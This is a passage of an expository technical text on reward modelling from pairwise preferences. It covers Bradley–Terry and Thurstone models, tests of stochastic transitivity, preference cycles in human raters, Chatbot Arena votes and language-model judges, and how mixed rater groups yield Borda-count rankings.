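A developer who generates 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score needs only the order of the scores, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which answer comes first. Sun and colleagues argue from this that a reward model doesn't need Bradley–Terry probabilities, as long as it ranks answers correctly.

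An alternative to the Bradley–Terry model treats the two answers in each pair separately. It labels every chosen answer "won" and every rejected answer "lost", then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one answer at a time. The classifier's log odds serve as the answer's score. This score reflects how often the answer wins against typical opponents, whereas Bradley–Terry estimates how often it would beat a particular one.

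Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing "golden" reward model supplied the training labels and also judged the answers that the new reward models selected. Bradley–Terry did better than the classifier when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, and worse at higher error rates, up to 38 per cent. At a fixed noise level, the classifier also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

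The researchers generated the errors with Bradley–Terry's logistic formula, so these results are not evidence that Bradley–Terry describes people badly. The classifier still did better because it was more robust to noise.

RLHF also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, not just the order of the answers. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best system multiplies that model's odds of giving answer A over answer B by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is A's lead in score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a lead of one point multiplies the odds by about 7, and a lead of two points by about 55. Doubling every gap would therefore produce a very different system, even though the order of the answers would stay the same.

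### What training learns when no scale fits

Training still produces scores when no scale fits, as in the earlier example where A beat B and B beat C 73 per cent of the time, but A beat C only 60 per cent. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true proportions on average. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average is over the pairs in the dataset, so pairs that appear more often count for more.

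The scores therefore depend on which pairs the developer shows to raters. The table gives the Bradley–Terry predictions for this example at different shares of judgements comparing A with C.

| Judgements of A against C, compared with each other pair | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| The same number | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Ten times as many | 56% | 56% | 62% |
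| *Raters' actual choices* | *73%* | *73%* | *60%* |

The raters' preferences are the same throughout, but A's lead over C shrinks from 1.74 points in the first row to 0.48 in the third. If a single scale fitted their choices, the first three rows would be identical. When the scale doesn't fit, an active selection rule that changes which pairs raters see also changes the scores that training converges to, and collecting more labels won't correct this.

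Pukdee and colleagues checked their result in a simulation with 16 items. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted proportions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the simulated choices followed Bradley–Terry and by 6.6 points when they didn't.

They also prove that Bradley–Terry holds whenever the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently from two pools, one of winners and one of losers. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of its frequency among the winners divided by its frequency among the losers, so an answer three times as common among the winners scores about 1.1. Developers therefore have reason to be careful with pairs in which someone wrote the better answer by editing the worse one, because the two answers are not independent. The Bradley–Terry formula can still hold for such pairs.

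### Comparisons against ratings

To test whether comparing answers works better than rating them, Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement on the same prompts and answers. Three to five annotators rated both answers in each pair on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving 7,118 pairs.

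Preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, though this was probably higher because the same annotators gave both. The comparisons also captured differences that the ratings missed, as annotators still had an overall preference 45.5 per cent of the time when two answers had the same helpfulness rating.

Agreement between annotators on the comparisons was only 0.49 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the filtering, which was bound to raise agreement because it removed disagreements.

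The researchers then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better answer is known.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into comparisons | 92.9 |
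| Ratings, then real comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counts three times. Comparisons did worse than ratings without this information and about as well with it. The best result in the table came from using ratings together with real comparisons, since converting the ratings into pairs added nothing.

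Converted ratings also did worse than real comparisons when Wang and colleagues used them to train AI systems with DPO. On AlpacaEval, where a language model acts as the judge, the system trained on converted ratings scored 32.6, while the one trained on real comparisons scored 40.4.

Differences of a few tenths on RewardBench mean little, especially because the researchers used the benchmark to choose the training settings. RewardBench also tests only whether a model correctly ranks two answers to the same prompt, so it does not measure the advantage ratings have in making scores comparable across prompts. The results do not support the claim that comparing is better than rating, but they suggest that each captures something the other misses.

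### Graded answers and ties

The strength of a preference can also stand in for repetition. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat each graded answer as an estimate of the proportion of people who would choose $y_1$ over $y_2$. They write this estimate as $Z$ and train on the loss

$$-Z \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$. If $Z$ is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary loss. A tie has $Z = 0.5$, and its loss is lowest when the scores are equal. If "slightly better" means $Z = 0.8$, the loss is lowest when $y_1$ leads by 1.39 points. A single graded judgement thus gives the model a finite distance to aim for, which Thurstone could get only from a proportion.

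For this to work, the annotators' average grade must equal the true proportion. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would prefer the answer. Existing guidelines can define the grades differently. In HelpSteer2-Preference, "slightly better" was for minor differences in clarity or formatting, and "much better" was for differences such as one answer being correct and the other incorrect. If nearly everyone prefers the better-formatted answer, reading "slightly better" as 75 per cent would understate how much people agree.

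Liu and colleagues tested their method with simulated annotators that satisfied the assumption. On RewardBench, a small Llama model reached 76.7 per cent accuracy with two-way labels, 80.2 per cent when ties were allowed, and 81.0 per cent with five grades. A small Gemma model improved from 82.4 to 85.8 per cent when ties were allowed, and five grades brought no further gain. On new pairs from the training dataset, the number of grades made almost no difference.

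A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with more ties, but the predicted proportions improved greatly. With no ties, the Llama model's average loss was 1.04, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50 per cent for every pair. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.33. Developers who discard near-ties as noise may therefore lose useful information about the distances between scores. Training only on ties failed completely, since a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

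## Testing whether choices fit one scale

Suppose a judge finds three items equally good and settles each pair with a coin toss. The three choices have eight equally likely outcomes. Six rank the items in a consistent order. The other two are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. So cycles occur a quarter of the time even though the judge has no circular preferences.

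Real differences between answers make chance cycles rarer but don't remove them. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and three answers are spaced one point apart, a rater who judges each pair once will still produce a cycle about 13 per cent of the time. A raw cycle rate is therefore hard to interpret, because the same 13 per cent could come from close answers that fit one scale perfectly or from distant answers that fit it badly.

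The usual way to check an annotator's consistency is to show the same pair again later, which takes extra time. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, instead proposed scoring annotators by how much more often than chance their pairwise choices among three items form a consistent order. But when annotators must pick a winner, chance alone gives a consistent order in 75 per cent of triples, and Amidei concluded that the measure doesn't suit forced choices. If annotators may declare ties, 13 of the 27 possible patterns are consistent, so the chance level drops to 48 per cent. Amidei also warned that very general criteria, such as overall quality, invite annotators to judge one pair by grammar and the next by fluency. Helpfulness, a common criterion for AI answers, is about as general.

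For larger sets, the statisticians Kendall and Smith found a way to count cycles from each item's number of wins. A triple that forms an order has exactly one item that beats the other two, so an item with $s$ wins is at the top of $s(s-1)/2$ such triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the cycles:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

Their coefficient of consistency is $1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of $T$. It equals 1 when the choices form a perfect order. In a large set, at most about a quarter of the triples can be cycles, and coin tosses produce about the same share, so random choices score near zero. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the coefficient to language models.

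### Three conditions, from loose to strict

Repeated judgements of each pair allow a better test because they give a proportion instead of a single winner. The loosest condition on these proportions is weak stochastic transitivity. If judges choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least half the time. The condition applies to the three items in any order, so an even split between A and C also breaks it if clear majorities favour A over B and B over C.

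Every case of Thurstone's law implies this condition. In his equation, the distance between two items is $x$ multiplied by a positive square root, and $x$ is positive exactly when judges favour the first item more than half the time. The majority therefore always favours the item higher on the scale, whatever the dispersions and correlations. Positions on a line can't form a cycle, so a majority cycle too strong to be chance refutes all five cases.

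This argument depends on the normal curve. Suppose that a judge's impression of A is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, that of B 1, 6 or 8, and that of C 3, 5 or 7. All three items average 5, but A scores higher than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B scores higher than C in five, and C scores higher than A in five. Impressions that vary along a single line can therefore produce a majority cycle if they are not normally distributed.

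Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at a rate at least as high as either of those. This holds in Case V and Bradley–Terry but can fail in Thurstone's law when dispersions are unequal. Suppose A, B and C are at 2, 1 and 0 on the scale, with dispersions of 3, 0.1 and 0.1 and no correlation. Judges then choose A over B 63 per cent of the time and B over C practically always, but A over C only 75 per cent of the time, because impressions of A vary so much that it quite often looks worse than both of the others. A single scale fits these choices perfectly if each item has its own dispersion as well as its own position.

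The strictest of the three conditions belongs to the Bradley–Terry model. Since the log odds for each pair equal a difference between two scores, going round a loop from A to B to C and back to A gives

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse, that if the log odds sum to zero around every loop and a chain of comparisons links all the items, some set of scores reproduces every proportion exactly. The proof sets one item's score to zero and finds every other score by adding up the log odds along a path to that item. Any two paths to an item give the same score because the log odds sum to zero around the loop they form.

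If a rater judges each pair in a triple once, with independent errors, the rule holds for that triple exactly when the two possible cycles are equally likely. Under Bradley–Terry, cycles can therefore occur, but neither direction is more likely than the other.

The table shows what each condition requires in the earlier example, where judges choose A over B and B over C 69 per cent of the time.

| Condition | Required share for A over C | What a violation rules out |
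|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | More than 50% | Bradley–Terry and every case of Thurstone's law |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 69% | Bradley–Terry, Case V and other models that use only the difference between two scores |
| Log odds sum to zero round the loop | 83.2% | Bradley–Terry |

Case V has its own version of the last rule, in which the $x$ values sum to zero. The two versions are so similar that choices which clearly violate one usually violate the other.

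When choices break the stricter conditions, the fitted scores can reverse the majority's ranking as well as distort the gaps between items. In an example adapted from Xing, raters choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent and B over C 88 per cent. The majority ranks A first, B second and C third, so the weak condition holds. But if each pair has the same number of judgements, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores put B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The scores predict that raters would choose A over B only 47 per cent of the time.

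### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for majority cycles in people comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles whose chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as the shaded part of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected choices to form a cycle because people would ignore the small difference in chances between neighbours and take the larger prize, but would find the difference between the first and last gambles too large to ignore and take the one more likely to win.

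Tversky screened 18 students and kept eight whose choices seemed to show this tendency. Each then judged every pair 20 times over several weeks. Most of the eight showed majority cycles of the expected kind, and Tversky reported many of them as statistically significant. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne pointed out that he had compared his test statistic with the wrong distribution. With the correct one, only one person's violation remained significant.

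Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made a deeper objection in two papers, *Testing Transitivity of Preferences on Two-Alternative Forced Choice Data* (2010) and *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person might have a consistent order of preference at every moment but change it from time to time. Suppose someone holds each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time. This person will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, so the majority choices form a cycle even though each order is consistent.

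They therefore tested a different condition. Any order of three items can agree with at most two of the choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". For someone who always has some consistent order in mind, the three proportions can't add up to more than 2:

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

Neither this condition nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. Someone who always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only 60 per cent of the time, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But the proportions for A over B, B over C and C over A are 1, 1 and 0.4, which add up to 2.4, so this person can't have had a consistent order every time they chose.

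The researchers had 18 people choose among Tversky's gambles, with the prizes raised for inflation, and among two other sets of five gambles. Each person judged every pair 20 times, as in Tversky's study. Nearly all the results were compatible with consistent orders that change over time. The 2011 paper also re-examined Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and concluded that many studies designed to produce intransitive choices had not shown intransitive preferences.

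This matters a great deal for a theory of rational choice but less for a reward model. A reward model has one fixed set of scores, and no such set can predict the majority's choice in all three pairs of a cycle, even if every rater was consistent at every moment. But Tversky chose the gambles and the people to find cycles, so his results show that majority cycles may be possible but are little evidence of how common they are among ordinary items.

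### Evidence that the weak condition holds

Tests in the tradition of Iverson and Falmagne assume that choices are transitive and reject this assumption only if there is enough evidence against it. A test may therefore find no violation just because there are too few judgements. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere, and accepts the condition only if the data are hard to reconcile with every possible majority cycle.

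For each triple, the test takes the observed proportions for A over B, B over C and C over A. A cycle in this direction would need all three true proportions to be at least one half. The test therefore looks at the proportions that fell below one half and adds up the evidence that each is really below it. With $n$ judgements per pair, a proportion $\hat p$ contributes

$$2n\left[\hat p \ln(2\hat p) + (1-\hat p)\ln(2-2\hat p)\right].$$

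It does the same for a cycle in the opposite direction, using the proportions above one half, and keeps the smaller total. The test statistic is the smallest total over all triples. If it exceeds 4.23, the researcher can conclude at the 5 per cent level that the weak condition holds for the whole set. Toyoda proves that, with enough judgements per pair, this threshold is right for any number of items.

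In the earlier example, raters choose A over B and B over C 73 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent. The formula gives about 105 judgements of each pair for this case, because the evidence that A beats C is weak. About 22 judgements of each pair are enough to reject the Bradley–Terry model, because the log odds sum to 1.58 round the loop, where the model predicts zero. Smaller departures need far more data. If the proportions are 69, 69 and 80 per cent, the log odds sum to only 0.21, and the test needs about 1,300 judgements of each pair.

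Toyoda checked the new test on simulated choices among 3, 10 and 15 items, with 100 to 900 judgements per pair. In the hardest case, where two pairs were exactly even, the test wrongly accepted the weak condition about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. An earlier procedure, which assumes that no pair is exactly even, wrongly accepted it much more often as the number of judgements grew. The earlier procedure was generally better at detecting true transitivity when raters chose the favourite only 55 per cent of the time, but the new test gained power faster when they chose it 65 per cent of the time.

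The new test requires the same number of judgements for every pair, so it can't handle most data on AI answers, where some pairs have many judgements and others none. Toyoda leaves for future work an extension to unequal numbers of judgements and a similar test for the strong condition.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing tested the loop-sum rule on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The public dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties, which were 31 per cent of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest group linked by these pairs had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, or about 200 votes per pair. A scale for 32 models has 31 adjustable positions, so the 74 pairs leave 43 independent loops for testing the rule.

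The test divides the log odds into a scale part and a cyclic part. The scale part comes from the set of scores that fits the log odds best, in the sense of least squares, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. The cyclic part is whatever remains, and no set of scores can represent any of it. The division looks like this for the example with proportions of 73, 73 and 60 per cent, if each pair has equal weight:

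| Choice | Log odds | Scale part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B over C | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −0.93 | 0.53 |

The scale part sums to zero round the loop, and the cyclic part has the same size and direction at every step. The sums of squares of the two parts over the loop add up to the sum of squares of the whole, so the cyclic part can be expressed as a share of that total. In this example the share is 39 per cent.

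The cyclic share on Chatbot Arena was 4.2 per cent. Some of this is bound to be chance, because even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, random errors in 74 proportions would not sum to zero round every loop. To estimate how much chance alone would produce, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and used them to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes, with the same number per pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 per cent in these simulations and exceeded 3.5 per cent in one in twenty of them. If the model were right, a share as large as the real one would be very unusual ($p = 0.008$). A second test, which compares the likelihood of the votes with and without the scale, gave almost the same result ($p = 0.007$).

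Still, the misfit is small. Xing measures it in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The best set of scores for the Arena data loses 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed proportions, and Xing estimates that about 0.0013 bits of this remain after accounting for sampling noise. For two evenly matched models, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted proportion. The three-answer example above loses about 0.044 bits, roughly thirteen times the 0.0034 bits lost on the Arena data.

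The result also depends somewhat on how the votes are handled. It stayed significant when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100, with $p$ values of 0.046 and 0.008. When each tie counted as half a win for both models, the $p$ value rose to 0.06, and adding pairs with few votes removed even this marginal significance. Counting ties this way pulls the proportions towards 50 per cent, which could hide a real cyclic part, but leaving them out discards nearly a third of the votes, which is also a strong choice.

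Xing also broke the votes down by type of prompt. The cyclic share was 8.1 per cent for coding prompts, where noise alone would give 4.5 per cent, and 4.1 per cent for creative prompts, where noise would give 2.9 per cent. Mathematical prompts showed no excess. The pattern would fit Xing's theory that cycles arise when voters can give only limited attention to a comparison, but there were too few votes of each type for a reliable test, and even the coding result was not significant ($p = 0.088$).

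Xing describes the finding as evidence against any scalar reward for these pooled votes, which is right if choices must follow the Bradley–Terry formula. But the finding doesn't rule out a single scale in Thurstone's broader sense. If some models are more erratic than others, their answers have larger dispersions, which produces a cyclic part even though each model has one position on a line. The small difference between the normal and logistic curves is a less likely explanation for the cyclic part, because the two curves almost agree at log odds up to about 1.8, the largest in the data. The test also doesn't show that any three models beat each other in a circle, because Xing didn't test the weak condition.

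The bigger limitation is that the items in this test are language models, whereas a reward model scores individual answers to a prompt. Each proportion on Chatbot Arena pools votes from many people on many prompts. One model may write better code and another better poems, so pooling can create a cyclic part even if a single scale fits every voter's choices on every prompt. Pooling can also hide a cyclic part if cycles run in different directions on different prompts and cancel out. The 74 pairs are also not a random sample, because the website chose which models to pair. Xing's analysis is good evidence that a leaderboard built from Bradley–Terry scores is slightly wrong, but only indirect evidence about the scores a reward model gives to two answers.

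### Three answers, one rater

A direct test would take one prompt with at least three answers and have the same person judge every pair, ideally more than once. Thurstone's study of 21 nationalities came close to this design. Each student judged every pair, but only once, which gave 1,330 complete triples per student. Data of this kind are scarce for AI answers. Many preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, which makes a cycle impossible. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) noted in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that there was no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

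Even a large dataset may not show whether people's preferences fit one scale. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Nearly all of them come from pairs of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The comment with the higher score from readers counts as preferred, and a pair is included only if that comment was posted later. Because these preferences are derived from numerical scores, they can't form a cycle, even if the readers' own preferences do.

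MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark, is more promising. It has six answers to each of 160 prompts, and human labels for 1,814 of the 2,400 possible pairs, so many sets of three answers have all three pairs labelled. But the labels come from many judges, so a cycle could come from disagreement between people. The judges were unanimous on only 1,132 of the labelled pairs. Wang, Zhang and Choi used these labels to measure how accurate language models are as judges, and did not report how often the human choices formed cycles.

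The closest human evidence Amidei cites is a 2017 study by Hui and Berberich, in which crowdworkers judged which of two documents was more relevant to a search query. The combined judgements were transitive when workers had to pick a winner, but not when they could declare a tie. Amidei suggests this may be because random judgements of three documents would be transitive 75 per cent of the time without ties and 48 per cent with them. None of this work reports how often one person's judgements of AI answers form cycles.

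Such a study needn't be very large if it uses the direction of cycles. Suppose two raters each judge all three pairs of the same triple, and both produce a cycle. Under Bradley–Terry, their cycles should run in the same direction only half the time, even if the raters have different scales, because neither rater's cycles would have a preferred direction. Agreement well above one half would therefore be evidence against the model for individual raters, and disagreement between raters could not account for it. The main drawback is that most triples would be uninformative. If each rater produces cycles 13 per cent of the time, both will do so on fewer than one triple in fifty.

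### Cycles in model judges

Far more data exist for model judges, which are language models used to pick the better of two answers. Cycles in their choices matter directly when those choices are the training labels for a reward model, but they are not evidence about people.

Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers and found cycles in 4.7 per cent of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. All three rates are below the 25 per cent that coin tosses would give. But the researchers did not estimate how many cycles a noisy judge with a perfect scale would produce on the same answers, so we can't tell from these rates whether a scale fits.

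How researchers combine a judge's verdicts also has a large effect on the intransitivity rate. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, so Wang, Zhang and Choi showed the judge every pair in both orders. On MT-Bench, combining the two final verdicts gave an intransitivity rate of about 2 per cent for GPT-4o and about 22 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When they averaged the judge's probabilities for each verdict before picking a winner, the rates fell to below 1 per cent for GPT-4o and between 2 and 4 per cent for Llama.

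Part of the reason is that the first method counts contradictory verdicts as a tie, and the researchers' definition of intransitivity covers inconsistencies involving ties as well as cycles. If A beats B and B ties with C, for example, A must beat C. A judge whose verdicts often change with the order will often break this rule. The 22 per cent therefore reflects Llama's sensitivity to order as well as any real circularity in its preferences.

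Having few cycles doesn't make a judge accurate, either. A judge that gives each answer a separate score and picks the higher one can never produce a cycle, even if its scores are nonsense. In the same experiments, asking Llama to explain its reasoning before comparing two answers made its choices more accurate but slightly less transitive.

Pokharel and colleagues used three small models to decide which of two people should have priority for housing or emergency care. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, whereas it fell towards zero in their Bradley–Terry simulations. They take this as a sign that real judgements behave differently from Bradley–Terry, but the comparison is uneven because the number of items grew in different ways. In the simulations, each new item extended the scale by another step, so most triples came to include items that were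 far apart and easy to order. For the real cases, the researchers drew smaller random samples from one fixed set. A random sample has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the full set, whether or not a single scale fits.

Their results show that a model with more transitive choices does not always have a more stable ranking. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings agreed best when the researchers repeated the procedure with a new sample of pairs, even though Qwen had the most cycles on three of the datasets.

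*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple scale for language models. In each of four tasks, seven open-weight models compared every possible pair of 50 items. The models judged which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared with four wordings of the instructions and in both orders, and the models judged each version repeatedly.

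The researchers measured how far the proportion for A over C fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires, and averaged this shortfall over all triples. In the example with 73, 73 and 60 per cent, the shortfall is 13 percentage points. To estimate how much shortfall noise alone would cause, they fitted a rising curve that predicts each proportion from the difference between two items' average win rates, without assuming a normal or logistic shape. They then simulated choices from the curve. The models' shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, even when the wording and order were held fixed. On the self-driving car dilemmas, the typical excess over the simulated shortfall for the model Gemma 3 12B was almost nine percentage points.

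Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single order with independent noise of the same kind for every item can explain these choices. Because they test strong transitivity, their result counts against Case V and Bradley–Terry but does not rule out a scale with unequal dispersions. They also show one majority cycle, which no case of Thurstone's law allows. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. However, 50 items contain 19,600 triples, so one striking example is little evidence of how common such cycles are.

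The excess also appeared when the models compared city populations, where a correct order exists. It was about six percentage points for OLMo 3 7B and almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 35B. DeepSeek-R1 14B was especially inconsistent about Denver, which ranked sometimes near the top of the list and sometimes near the bottom. Cycles in a model judge's choices can therefore come from confusion about facts.

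## Raters who disagree, and models that allow cycles

Case II, Thurstone's extension of his law from one observer to a group, assumes that the group's impressions of an item follow a bell curve. Thurstone thought this assumption might fail if judges had prejudices "for or against particular elements of the specimen". Suppose a handwriting specimen has ornate capitals, which half the judges love and half hate. Their impressions will have two peaks, with few near the average. A single position and dispersion can represent the wide spread of opinion, but not the split into two groups.

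Raters can disagree about many elements of AI answers, including jokes, warnings and bullet points. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) illustrates the problem with coffee. One rater likes it iced and another likes it hot, but the dataset records only the temperatures and the choices, not who made them. A model that assumes a single rater then matches neither person's preferences. In the simplest version, one rater ranks iced coffee first, lukewarm second and hot last, while the other has the reverse order. Every pair splits evenly, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, even though neither rater would pick lukewarm first.

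### How consistent raters produce a cycle

Three raters compare three answers to a question about a slow laptop. Answer A is the shortest, B the most thorough and C the friendliest, and each rater has a clear order of preference.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer answer A to answer B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's choices form a cycle, although no single rater's do. This is Condorcet's paradox. One person who switched equally often between the three raters' orders would produce the same proportions, but here each rater is consistent, so a separate scale for each rater would predict every choice. The best a single scale can do is give all three answers equal scores, which predicts an even split in each pair instead of the actual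 two-to-one split.

If three raters each ordered three answers at random, their majority choices would form a cycle one time in 18. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, even with only three raters. But real raters' orders are not random, and people who broadly agree produce far fewer cycles. Raters can also disagree a lot without producing any. If they differ only in their ideal answer length, and each prefers answers closer to it, the majority's choices always form an order. The small cyclic part that Xing found in Chatbot Arena votes could come from a mixture of voters who agree about most things.

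### What one score learns from a mixed group

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on a mixed group ranks answers by their Borda count. This is an answer's average win rate against the other answers, and it matches an old voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The reason lies in how training settles. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each answer add up to the wins that the answer actually had:

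$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Raising an answer's score raises every term on the left, so an answer with more wins needs a higher score. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair appears equally often, and that training can set each answer's score freely.

The answer with the highest win rate need not be the one with the highest average utility, meaning the average of how much it is worth to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example:

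| Answer | Worth to 60% of raters | Worth to 30% | Worth to 10% | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

A has by far the highest average utility, and 60 per cent of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90 per cent of the time, so the fitted scores put B first, as in the earlier example adapted from Xing. If the developer had never shown C to raters, A would have ranked first.

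The Borda count uses only where each rater ranks an answer, so a strong preference counts no more than a mild one. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, but the poorer minority needs the information badly. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Average utility would be higher if the chatbot included it, but the researchers don't recommend maximising average utility in every case, because the people with the most extreme preferences can then determine the result.

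The two rankings agree when raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. This condition is close to Case V, which assumes equal dispersions. It fails badly in the table, because opinions of A range from 0 to 10 while everyone gives C the same value.

When raters disagree, collecting more comparisons can't in general recover average utility. Suppose half the raters in one group think answer B is worth 3 more than answer A, and half think it is worth 1 less. In a second group, half think B is worth 1 more and half think it is worth 3 less. Both groups split evenly between A and B, but B has the higher average utility in the first group and the lower in the second.

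Raters who understand the Borda count can also exploit it. In the table, the people who like A best prefer B to C. If some of them, making up slightly more than 10 per cent of all raters, pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 60 per cent and A would get the top score.

### What disagreement can reveal

Raters of AI answers agree only modestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. When it used the original criterion, its choices matched the human labels 63 per cent of the time, which they note is about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own annotators in 2022. Human judges also disagreed often in MT-Bench and, before filtering, in the newer HelpSteer2-Preference data.

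Such figures could come entirely from raters wavering between answers of similar quality, so they are not by themselves evidence of groups with different preferences. If every rater had the same scale and every pair were 1.1 points apart, each rater would choose the better answer about 75 per cent of the time, and two raters would agree on 63 per cent of pairs.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how little can be learned from anonymous choices about why raters disagree. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. They may all be wavering, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or they may all think the answers are tied and pick one because the form requires a choice. The data would look the same in all three cases, but a developer might want to collect more labels in the first, offer different answers to different people in the second,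 and allow ties in the third.

A second judgement from the same rater can tell lasting disagreement from wavering. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the probability that two different raters disagree about a pair, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the probability that one rater gives different answers on two occasions. Then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the variance between raters in their average choice, with a choice of one answer counted as +1 and of the other as −1. If 73 per cent of choices favour A, two different raters disagree 39 per cent of the time. If individual raters also contradict themselves 39 per cent of the time, they have no lasting differences. If they never contradict themselves, all the disagreement is lasting. The formula requires the two judgements to be independent, so a rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided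 than they are. Letting raters decline to choose reveals the share of hidden ties.

Saravanan and colleagues checked this only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous labels for each question. Typical preference datasets have one.

Even lasting disagreement doesn't show which types of rater are present. Compare two groups:

| Group | Half the raters | The other half | Split in every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
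| X | A, then B, then C | C, then B, then A | 50–50 |
| Y | B, then A, then C | C, then A, then B | 50–50 |

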